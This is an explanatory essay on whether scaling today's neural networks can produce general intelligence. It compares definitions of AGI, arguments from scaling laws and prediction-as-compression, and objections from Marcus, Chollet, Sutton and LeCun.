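# Can incremental scaling of current AI systems produce general intelligence?

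## What "scaling", "current systems" and "general intelligence" mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine's ability to do, or learn to do, the wide range of cognitive tasks that people can. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are large neural networks, which have improved for years as developers put more computing power, data and money into them, a process called scaling. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that scaling current kinds of systems is enough to reach general intelligence. Opponents think something of a different kind is also needed. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly about what the terms mean.

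### How developers build a current system, and what they can scale

A neural network is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The parameters start out random, so the output does too. Training adjusts them in small steps until the output becomes useful.

It begins with pretraining. Developers collect an enormous amount of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers measure the network's predictions by the loss, which is the average of −log *p*,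 where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. The loss on a token is about 0.69 if *p* is one half and about 4.6 if *p* is one in a hundred. A lower loss is better, and the loss that matters is the one on text outside the training data.

Networks trained this way acquire knowledge and reasoning because these improve their predictions, though nothing in the procedure aims at either. For example, a network that can multiply will do better at guessing what follows "37 × 24 =". In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that predicting the next word takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and that mastering language gives a system access to almost everything else.

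In pretraining, developers can scale the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so doubling both parameters and tokens quadruples the compute. Loss falls fairly regularly as these quantities grow, and researchers call the curves fitted to this trend scaling laws.

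A pretrained model can continue any text but is not very good at completing tasks. Developers address this with reinforcement learning. They give the model tasks whose results a program or another model can grade, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a software bug with a test that shows whether the fix works. The model makes many attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the steps taken in successful attempts more likely. Developers can scale this training by increasing the number and variety of tasks, the number of attempts at each task, and the length of each attempt. Tasks are harder to scale because someone or something must be able to tell a good result from a bad one.

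A model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed after training, but it can use more compute to answer a question. It can write out a long chain of reasoning first, or try a problem fifty times and keep the best attempt. This inference-time compute is needed again for every question, though better training can reduce the amount. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

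A model by itself only produces tokens. Surrounding software, usually called a harness or scaffold, turns some of those tokens into actions, such as searching the web, clicking a mouse or running a program. It then feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next step. A harness can also store notes and hand parts of a job to other copies of the model, so developers can scale the number of steps and copies too. Test scores depend on the harness more than you would think from the headlines. Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar problems, using OpenAI's own harness, and Franzen points out that the models on the public leaderboard may have run under other configurations.

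"Current systems", then, covers the whole assembly, and developers have been enlarging every part at once. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, in its largest training run so far. Astra was also the first OpenAI model for which earlier models did a significant share of the training supervision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting models use more computing power when they answer. Someone who says "scaling works" in 2026 may therefore mean something quite different from what the phrase meant in 2020, when it referred mostly to pretraining.

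### Three readings of the question

On the strict reading, the claim is that making everything larger, without changing the training method, produces general intelligence. Astra is poor evidence for this, however capable it is, because OpenAI changed the method as well as the size.

The broad reading allows a steady series of modest changes to the method, such as cleaner data, more efficient arithmetic and better tasks for reinforcement learning. The resulting system would still be recognizably similar to today's.

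On the indirect reading, scaled systems only have to become good enough at research to find whatever else general intelligence requires, even if they never become generally intelligent themselves. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses "Recursive AI" to mean a system that can carry out the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input, and lists it separately from AGI because it could arrive earlier or later. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, likewise treats automated AI research as a separate milestone, which developers might reach before they have systems that can do most other jobs.

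Suppose that in 2029 a team of AI agents, scaled-up descendants of Astra that still cannot retain what they learn from one month to the next, invents a way of learning that is not based on predicting tokens. Engineers use it to build a machine that matches people in all areas. This would confirm the indirect reading but not the strict or broad one, because the scaled systems did not match people themselves. To separate the strict reading from the broad one, engineers could run the 2026 recipe unchanged with a thousand times the compute. If that system falls short, but another using the same compute and a recipe with forty modest improvements succeeds, the broad reading is right and the strict one has failed at that scale.

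The broad reading has no sharp boundary. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a model might gain lasting memory from an add-on module that keeps adjusting its parameters in response to experience. If this worked, one camp could call it a modest improvement to current systems, and the other could call it the missing ingredient that critics had in mind. A prediction about scaling is therefore much more useful if its author specifies beforehand which changes would count as new.

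### What counts as general intelligence

The term AGI caught on among researchers who thought their field had grown narrow. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes it as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess and could do nothing else. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter formally defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition indicates what would make an agent more intelligent, but it sets no threshold for general intelligence. Four later proposals try to set one, or at least to specify what to measure.

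Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth of its abilities and the depth of each. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. The list has ten parts: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 for reasoning and 0 for long-term memory storage. These scores are now out of date, but their unevenness shows why Hendrycks and colleagues distrust the total. A system could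 score 90 with a zero for long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They also warn that a strength can hide a gap, as when a model that cannot permanently learn a project holds all of it in working memory instead.

In 2023, a Google DeepMind group led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed separate scales for how many tasks an AI system can do and how well it does them. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. The performance scale runs from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". As Todd explains it, a competent AGI matches the median skilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an expert AGI matches the 90th percentile. This is more useful than a single yes or no, but, as Scientific American notes, the group did not specify which tasks count or how many a system must do to be general.

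In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues against measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task with enough data or built-in knowledge. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how much the tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, the one that needed ten rounds is more intelligent than the one that needed ten million.

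The best-known definition of AGI is economic. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues reject this kind of standard because a narrow product, such as the iPhone, can make a lot of money. The iPhone example does not quite apply to the charter, which refers to work rather than revenue. However, the charter's definition does not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether physical work counts.

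Another view is that general intelligence, which all four proposals assume, does not exist. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities, and some abilities interfere with each other. Even if she is right, one can still ask which human abilities scaling will reproduce, and that may be the better question.

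### One system, four verdicts

Imagine a system that writes, calculates, programs and plans better than nine in ten skilled professionals. Employers prefer it to people for jobs that account for 60 percent of all wages. It needed trillions of words of training text to become this good, and it needs thousands of examples to learn a really unfamiliar skill. It retains nothing from one day to the next except its written notes.

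| Definition | Is it AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | It scores nothing for long-term memory storage, so it cannot get above 90 out of 100 |
| Levels and breadth (Morris and others) | Probably, at the "Expert" level | It passes on most lists of tasks, but could drop a level or more if the list leans heavily on learning new skills |
| Efficiency at new skills (Chollet) | Very little of it | It learns far more slowly from experience than a person does |
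| Economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Yes, if "most" refers to wages | It outperforms people in more than half of paid work |

Whether the scaling hypothesis holds depends on which definition of general intelligence is used. Under the charter's definition, a developer who built this system through sheer spending would have proved the hypothesis. Under Chollet's, that spending would itself count against the system, and scaling would help only if larger models also learned more from each example.

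Forecasts vary widely with the definition used. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labor. They also found that large disagreements remain even when people share a definition and look at the same data.

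### Has it already happened?

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by four scholars, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson's article for the University of California San Diego summarizes their argument. They say general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike design or superhuman abilities, since no individual person would pass such tests. They sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation and literacy, then olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and finally revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argue that leading models had met the lower two, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on less evidence. They also reject Chollet's standard, because they don't count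 slow learning against a system. In a passage that a commenter quotes under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they remark that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply by the psychologist Gary Marcus with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, argues that performance on tests, however broad, is weak evidence of general intelligence, because developers can train for the tests and very different processes can produce the same answers. In one comparison it describes, language models often agreed with human judges about how reliable a news source was, but stayed confident when the evidence was thin and the humans held back. This objection counts against any argument based only on test results. It counts less against a system that does unfamiliar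 work for months in ordinary workplaces, because developers can't train it for tasks they don't know about in advance. The reply also relies on weaknesses of the models of early 2026, such as trouble with long tasks, and that part of the argument becomes more dated with each new release.

By September, vendors were making the claim that philosophers had made earlier. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried reports that Brockman personally believes the company has reached AGI but leaves it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing, and concludes that the term has become marketing. A kinder explanation is that the term was precise enough when AGI was far off, but is too vague now that systems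 are closer to it.

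## The case that scaling is enough

People who think scaling is enough have two main arguments. The historical argument is that researchers have repeatedly expected other approaches to beat large amounts of computing power, and been wrong. The theoretical argument is that a system can't predict text really well without understanding what the text is about.

### The history, and the bets on it

The best-known version of the historical argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton sees the same pattern in field after field. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a cruder method that can use more computation eventually overtakes theirs. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 through massive search of possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had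 tried to give computers a human understanding of chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs containing expert knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Building human knowledge into a system makes sense if the available computation is fixed, but vastly more becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes.

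Sutton's essay recommends search and learning because both keep improving with more computation. It doesn't predict that language models will become generally intelligent, and Sutton has since criticized them. A 2026 Econlib retrospective on the essay objects that scaling still depends on human ingenuity in designing and steering the systems. A commenter replied that asking for better learning algorithms doesn't refute Sutton, which seems right. The history supports the broad reading, in which methods also improve, at least as well as the strict one.

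OpenAI bet on scale early. *Better language models and their implications*, from February 2019, introduced GPT-2, which had learned only to predict the next word. Without training for these tasks, it could answer questions about a passage, translate and summarize at a rudimentary level. GPT-3 followed in May 2020. It was 117 times larger and could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

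In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020), the writer Gwern Branwen took GPT-3 as evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks and more sophisticated behavior will emerge, because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In Branwen's account, DeepMind held a weaker version and expected to invent the right algorithms one by one, roughly as modules of a mammal's brain, and then enlarge each of them. OpenAI had less money and could not compete with DeepMind that way, so it bet on scale and set up a for-profit company to pay for the computers.

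Branwen named Dario Amodei among the believers at OpenAI. Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. Another co-founder was Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous.

Even the strong hypothesis is not quite the strict reading. Branwen considered GPT-3's design obsolete and expected better ones.

### From prediction to intelligence

The theoretical argument has four steps:

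1. To predict varied text better and better, a system must model whatever produced the text.
2. Prediction is equivalent to compression, so a better predictor captures more of the world's structure.
3. Large neural networks find this structure if they have enough compute and data.
4. General intelligence includes nothing that this process cannot find.

Branwen explains the first step by following a network through training. The loss is the one described earlier, but measured in bits per character, using base-2 logarithms. An untrained network needs 8 bits for each character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the network's sentences begin to make sense.

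After that, the gains are tiny. Take the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A network that hasn't learned how pronouns work has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so predicting the pronoun perfectly would lower the average loss by only 0.014 bits per character. Mistakes such as treating a dead person in a story as alive add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

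Suppose a detective novel 500,000 characters long ends with the detective naming one of six suspects. A network that predicts only that a name comes next might spread its probability evenly over a thousand names, giving a loss of about 10 bits on the correct one. If it has kept track of the suspects, the loss falls to 2.6 bits. If it has also learned that the obvious suspects in such books are usually innocent, it might narrow the field to three, for a loss of 1.6 bits. To do much better, it has to solve the case. Perhaps the gardener claimed to have slept all night, but earlier described a storm that began at two in the morning. A network that uses this contradiction to give the gardener a 95% probability has a loss of just 0.07 bits.

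Branwen writes that "the last bits are deepest" because solving the case in a detective novel saves 2.5 bits compared with knowing the list of suspects, which is 0.000005 bits per character when spread over the whole novel.

The author also had an easier job than the network, because the author chose the murderer before planting the clues, and the network has to infer the murderer from them. Predicting a published proof can likewise be harder than writing it down, because its author may have needed months of failed attempts that never reached the page. Learning from human text therefore doesn't obviously limit a predictor to human ability.

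One objection is that a network could predict well by using shortcuts. To predict the murderer's name in a detective novel, for example, it might pick the name that comes up most often in the last chapter. Proponents of scaling answer that shortcuts stop working when the data is varied enough. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers below a thousand has a million entries, and one for numbers below a million has a trillion, but the rule for addition stays the same size. Branwen argues that networks memorize first, because that is easier to learn, and switch to the general rule when there is too much to memorize.

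There is some direct evidence that learning to predict can lead a network to model what lies behind its data. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), a debate between an invented believer and skeptic, describes an experiment with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "E3 D3". They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet they could reconstruct the positions of the pieces from its internal state. But Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, so we can't conclude that a network will form an equally complete model of a murder investigation or an economy.

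### Prediction as compression

Any predictor can serve as a file compressor. The compressor gives shorter codes to tokens to which the predictor assigns higher probabilities. The ideal code for a token with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits long. Pretraining minimizes the average of this length, so training a language model also trains a compressor.

Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, tested this with Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, using news articles published a year after the models were released. The ordinary compression program gzip needed 3.03 bits to store each byte of text, which is roughly one character of English. The smallest Qwen3 model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, needed 0.80 bits, and the largest, with 14 billion, needed 0.60.

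This comparison unfairly favors the model over gzip, because whoever opens the compressed file also needs the model. Greene's news sample was 1 megabyte, while the smallest model takes up about 600 megabytes. If you include its size, that model beats zstd, a newer compression program similar to gzip, only on collections larger than about 2.9 gigabytes.

The sender can avoid sending a trained network if both sender and recipient start with identical untrained networks and train them on each piece of text as it is sent, so that the two always match. *tufazip* (He, 2026) uses a variant that starts from a small trained network of 4.33 megabytes. It compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105 megabytes, or 0.84 bits per byte, including the starting network and the decoder. With this method, the file size depends on the network's errors throughout training, so a network that learns slowly compresses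 badly even if it ends up predicting very well. This makes the file size a closer match to Chollet's idea of intelligence than the final loss is.

The skeptic's deeper objection in Patel's debate is that a compression is not itself intelligent. Einstein was intelligent because he could discover relativity, and knowing the theory afterwards didn't make him more so. Likewise, the training process compresses the text, and the model is only the result. The best answer is that GPT-3 can learn tasks from examples in its prompt, which nobody designed it to do. If part of what training produces is an ability to learn, the distinction between the compressor and the compression becomes less clear, although learning within one prompt is a much smaller achievement than discovering relativity.

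Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, but a better compressor has not necessarily captured more of the world, since it may just have memorized more names and phrases. Branwen suggested measuring models against people, who reach about 0.7 bits per character when guessing the next character of English text. Branwen asked how anyone could deny that a model that got below this level, predicting every text as well as a person could, truly understood everything.

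Average loss turned out to be a poor measure of general intelligence. The 14-billion-parameter model in Greene's test got down to 0.60, and nobody considers it a general intelligence. The comparison with people is rough because the texts are different, but Patel's skeptic had already pointed out in 2023 that models beat people at predicting the next token. A model can do better on average because it knows far more facts and stock phrases than any person, yet still do worse on the rare token that takes thought. Branwen's stricter condition, matching people on *every* text, avoids this problem, but average loss doesn't show whether a model meets it.

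### Does training find the structure?

A saving of 0.000005 bits per character is a very weak training signal. Branwen admits having found the argument unconvincing for years, partly for this kind of reason. Perhaps the signal is so weak that learning to reason would take more text than exists. Perhaps networks would keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason, or would need a different architecture for abstract thought. Some known algorithms would be intelligent in theory but need a computer larger than the universe, and pretraining might have been another.

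One answer is that a general skill helps to predict many kinds of text, so the training data as a whole provides a much stronger signal for it than a single novel does. Keeping track of who knows what helps a model predict the end of a detective story, but also court reports, diplomatic history and office email.

The other answer is that scaling worked. GPT-3 learned things that smaller models had not, and the loss kept falling about as forecast. Patel's believer adds that engineers had steam engines for a century before anyone fully understood thermodynamics.

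This is a good reason to expect further progress, but it doesn't show where that progress leads. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively when GPT-3's abilities would appear, or who could say what the next drop in loss would bring. Forecasting had not improved much by November 2026, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which level of loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

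The economist Joshua Gans offers a different reason for doubt. In his mathematical model, as described by Econlib, scaling improves average quality but leaves errors scattered unpredictably, so a system can answer one question and fail at a nearly identical one. Gans represents knowledge as points in a landscape. Scaling adds points, but gaps always remain between them. This model assumes that the system fills in between known examples, while those who believe scaling is enough claim that large networks learn rules. A system that has learned the rule for addition has no gap between 412 + 95 and 413 + 95. Real systems probably do some of both, and the proportion may vary by subject.

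### Does prediction leave anything out?

Intelligence also involves acting, which includes choosing what to try, noticing when it fails, and handling objects. Text mostly records the results of thinking, and it conveys poorly how an object such as a shoelace feels to the touch.

Supporters of scaling reply that models can also predict camera images and the movements of a robot arm, since these can be turned into tokens just as text can. They add that text is full of people pursuing goals, so a system that predicts it well learns how people pursue goals. Branwen gives the example of SayCan, a robot system in which a language model worked out the steps for fetching someone a can of Coke.

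Theoretical work supports giving prediction a central place. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes "Universal AI" as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. In the version developed by Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the report, an ideal predictor forecasts the consequences of every possible course of action, and the agent takes the course with the highest expected reward. Prediction is the main part of this design, but the agent also needs a reward and a way to search through the actions. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are practical ways of adding these. The theory also ignores limits on computation, so it doesn't show whether a real network will ever come close. Genewein and colleagues think the current approach might run into its limits by the end of the decade, or might not.

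This is the weakest of the four steps. Because it covers everything that intelligence includes, a single missing ability would refute it, and no number of successes can prove it. Lasting memory may be one such missing ability, since a model can predict very well with parameters that never change after training. Branwen did not really defend this step either, writing in the essay that GPT was "not the whole picture, but a big part" of general intelligence.

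### The argument in 2026

By 2026 the leading developers were using much more than pretraining, and the argument for scaling had changed to account for this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the current version in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki writes that the techniques that seem to give modern AI its particular abilities mostly make use of intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, divides the work similarly: pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply what it knows.

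This is plausible because reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. Patel's believer imagines a model that writes 500 lines of working code once in a hundred attempts, which is enough for training to build on. A network with random parameters would never produce the 500 lines, so training would have nothing to reward.

Pachocki's article included OpenAI's loss figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that these have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. But the same figures can count against Pachocki. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's base models hardly improved between 2023 and late 2025, so nearly all of the company's progress then came from later training and the move to reasoning models. Kaplan made a similar point about Anthropic in *Measuring model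 capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capabilities index.

Pachocki could reply that the ability was already in the base models and took years to bring out. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, because any skill that appears during reinforcement learning could count as one that was there all along. A fairer test would be to give a weak base model and a strong one the same later training and measure how much of the gap remains. Reinforcement learning can also sometimes work without a pretrained predictor. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. However, a computer can tell at once who has won a game of chess, which is not true of success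 in most work. Pachocki is probably right about language models if "harness" means that pretraining comes first and matters a great deal. There is much less evidence for the claim if the word means that later training adds no abilities of its own. The broad reading of the scaling claim is compatible with both meanings, because developers can scale both kinds of training.

### The argument from brains

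People who think scaling is enough cite the human brain as a precedent. Branwen compares strong neural networks, as "just" larger versions of weak ones, to human brains, which look much like larger versions of other primates' brains. Patel cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that the human brain has about as many neurons as you would expect of a primate brain of its mass. Brains scale less well among rodents and insect-eating mammals, whose larger-brained species have far fewer neurons than their brain mass would suggest.

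Patel's believer concludes that evolution found a design that scales, much as AI researchers did with the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. On this view, a brain three times the size and some fine-tuning were enough to overcome the chimpanzee's mental limits. If so, a large difference in intelligence does not require an equally large difference in design. That is useful evidence against the view that human reasoning must depend on some special organ that other animals lack.

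Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts are weaker as evidence about language models, because two brains with the expected number of neurons can still differ in how the neurons connect and how they change with experience. Brain size alone doesn't explain human intelligence either, since elephants and whales have larger brains than we do. People also have language, and each generation starts with what earlier ones worked out. The believer in Patel's debate also credits language with starting a cycle in which genes and culture improved together. A chimpanzee with a brain three times larger might not be very intelligent if it had nobody to talk to.

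The comparison with rodents suggests that scaling works very well with the right design and badly with the wrong one, but it doesn't show which kind the transformer is. As Branwen described them in 2020, DeepMind's researchers also thought that a human-level system would be little more than an enlarged rat-level one, but they expected to spend another decade or two inventing the parts.

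## The case that scaling cannot get there

Critics who expect scaling to fall short agree on little else. The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks are unreliable with rules, and François Chollet thinks developers mistake stored skill for intelligence. Rich Sutton objects that a language model does not learn from the results of its actions, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, objects that it cannot predict them. A group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij goes furthest, with a theorem meant to rule out learning humanlike intelligence from data at all. Most of these arguments count against the strict reading of the scaling hypothesis. Fewer count against the broad reading, and only the theorem would count against the indirect one.

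### Rules and unfamiliar cases

Marcus has argued since the late 1990s that training fits a network to its examples, so the network performs reliably only on cases that resemble them. People can also learn abstract rules, such as "repeat what you are given", and apply them to things they have never encountered. If general intelligence needs such rules and training doesn't reliably produce them, larger networks and more examples will make failures rarer without eliminating them.

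In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus describes a small network that learns to copy binary numbers. All its training examples are even, so they end in 0. Afterwards it can copy even numbers it has not seen, but if you give it 1111 it returns 1110. The part of the network that produces the last digit has only been trained to produce 0, and it gains nothing from what the other parts have learned about copying.

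Transformers largely avoid this failure because they use the same parameters at every position in the text. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described components of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. These components work even on random sequences, so the networks have learned something very like a rule with a blank in it. Marcus's claim about reliability holds up better. Language models in 2023 could explain long multiplication but still get the product of two five-digit numbers wrong.

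Marcus often says that networks interpolate but can't extrapolate. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, a 2021 paper that LeCun co-wrote, uses the geometric definition, in which a new case counts as interpolation if it lies inside the region that the training examples enclose. When each example consists of hundreds of numbers, new cases almost never do, so any network that works at all is extrapolating. Marcus can answer that he means resemblance to the training examples, not geometry. But then he needs a way to measure resemblance before seeing whether the network succeeds, because otherwise his claim could fit any result.

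A current system can also get every digit right by writing and running a short multiplication program. Marcus counts this as support for his view, since the program supplies the exact rule that the network lacks. Someone who holds the broad reading counts it as an ordinary use of the harness. They agree about what the system does but disagree about what to credit for the result. Marcus's argument is therefore strongest against the strict reading. It has force against the broad reading only if some important rules cannot be written as programs.

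Chollet's argument would hold even if networks had no trouble with rules. He defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, which is roughly a system's skill on unfamiliar tasks divided by its relevant knowledge and experience. Training a model on ten thousand puzzles of one type raises its score on those puzzles, but also adds to its relevant experience, so the model may be no more intelligent than before. If scaling mostly works this way, benchmark scores can rise for years without any increase in intelligence.

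Chollet designed the ARC tests to tell the two apart. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. As developers scaled up pretraining, scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 to about 5% for GPT-4o four years later. They jumped when OpenAI trained a model to reason at length before answering, and Chollet accepted that this model could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier ones could not. These results count against the strict reading, taken as a claim about pretraining, but support the broad reading, because the improvement came from a new method within the same family of systems.

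The denominator of Chollet's fraction counts only knowledge relevant to the task. If a model has read a trillion words unrelated to a new game and then learns it in ten rounds, those words don't count against the model. So scaling could raise intelligence even by Chollet's standard, if broad training makes later learning faster. Astra's 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it can. Chollet could still object that the system used far more computation on each problem than a person would, but that objection is about cost, which developers have been good at reducing.

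### Learning from what happens

*The Bitter Lesson* won Sutton many admirers among people who believe in scaling, so his criticism of language models in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel got a lot of attention. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Having a goal means that some outcomes are better for you than others, and learning to achieve it means acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. Pretraining includes none of this, he argues, because the network predicts what a person would write next and its predictions have no effect on the text.

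A chess network trained on records of amateur games learns which moves amateurs make, including their typical blunders, because nothing in the records marks a move as good except that somebody played it. A system that plays its own games learns which moves win. Sutton thinks animal intelligence comes overwhelmingly from this second kind of learning, and that even children learn much less by imitation than people suppose. He also applies the argument of his own essay to language models. He considers training on human text another way of building human knowledge into a machine, so he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake it. Alison Gopnik similarly regards language models as a cultural technology, closer to libraries than to minds.

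But reinforcement learning supplies most of what Sutton says is missing, and developers now use it heavily. A model rewarded for fixing a software bug has a goal in Sutton's sense, and the test result is a consequence of what the model did. Sutton's argument therefore defeats the strict reading only if scaling is limited to pretraining, a position hardly anyone defended by 2026.

The remaining objection is about when learning happens. Suppose an agent that orders parts for a factory discovers in March that one supplier always delivers late. Its parameters don't change, so in April it will again expect that supplier to deliver on time unless it or someone else has left a note. Sutton considers learning throughout life central to intelligence, and a machine that stops learning at release lacks it. The broad reading survives this objection if developers can fix the problem by running the same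 kind of training continuously, but fails if they need a new kind of learner. The indirect reading survives in either case, since a research agent with good notes could help invent that learner.

### Text and the physical world

LeCun, for several years the most prominent critic of language models, left Meta to start AMI Labs, which is building an alternative. He believes that machines can reach human-level intelligence, although he dislikes the word "general" because he considers human intelligence highly specialized, as Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence* reports. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a May 2025 interview in which he ruled out reaching human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). Because he said "just", he was denying the strict reading. He went further in an April 2026 talk, described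 in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), where he treated language models as essentially a dead end and dismissed the industry's bet on them as "complete BS".

One of Yann LeCun's arguments that text alone will never be enough for human-level intelligence is that a four-year-old has already taken in as much raw data by eye as the largest language models get from text. *Yann LeCun: training AI on text alone can never reach human-level intelligence* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese-language report, gives the figures. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. At three bytes a token, that is under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, which comes to 115 terabytes.

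LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Someone looking at a wall sees nearly the same thing from one moment to the next, while people write most text to tell someone something. Children born blind also develop ordinary human intelligence from far less sensory data, though they do have touch and movement. And the comparison counts only against training on text alone. The scaling hypothesis allows developers to add video, which by LeCun's figures would give them an enormous new supply of data.

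LeCun's other argument, which doesn't depend on quantities, is that a system that acts must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, or it can't ensure that they are safe or will accomplish the task. He made this argument at a meeting in Seoul in October, as reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026). LeCun calls the part of the system that makes these predictions a world model. Given the current state of the world and a possible action, it predicts the resulting state. A system with such a model can plan by predicting the results of many sequences of actions and choosing the one with the best outcome. LeCun said at Brown that almost none of today's agents can predict the consequences of their actions.

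According to Nam, LeCun argues that a next-token predictor couldn't learn to do this because predicting the next word works well where sequences are predictable, as in code and mathematics, but most of what happens in the real world is much less predictable. A language model chooses from a fixed list of perhaps a hundred thousand tokens, so it can give each one a probability. A video has too many possible next frames for that. A network trained to predict every pixel anyway tends to average over the possibilities and produce a blur.

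AMI Labs is working on a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts abstract descriptions of a scene instead of pixels. One network turns camera images into these descriptions, and another predicts the next description. When a glass falls off a table, the system should predict that the glass will break, but not where each splinter will land.

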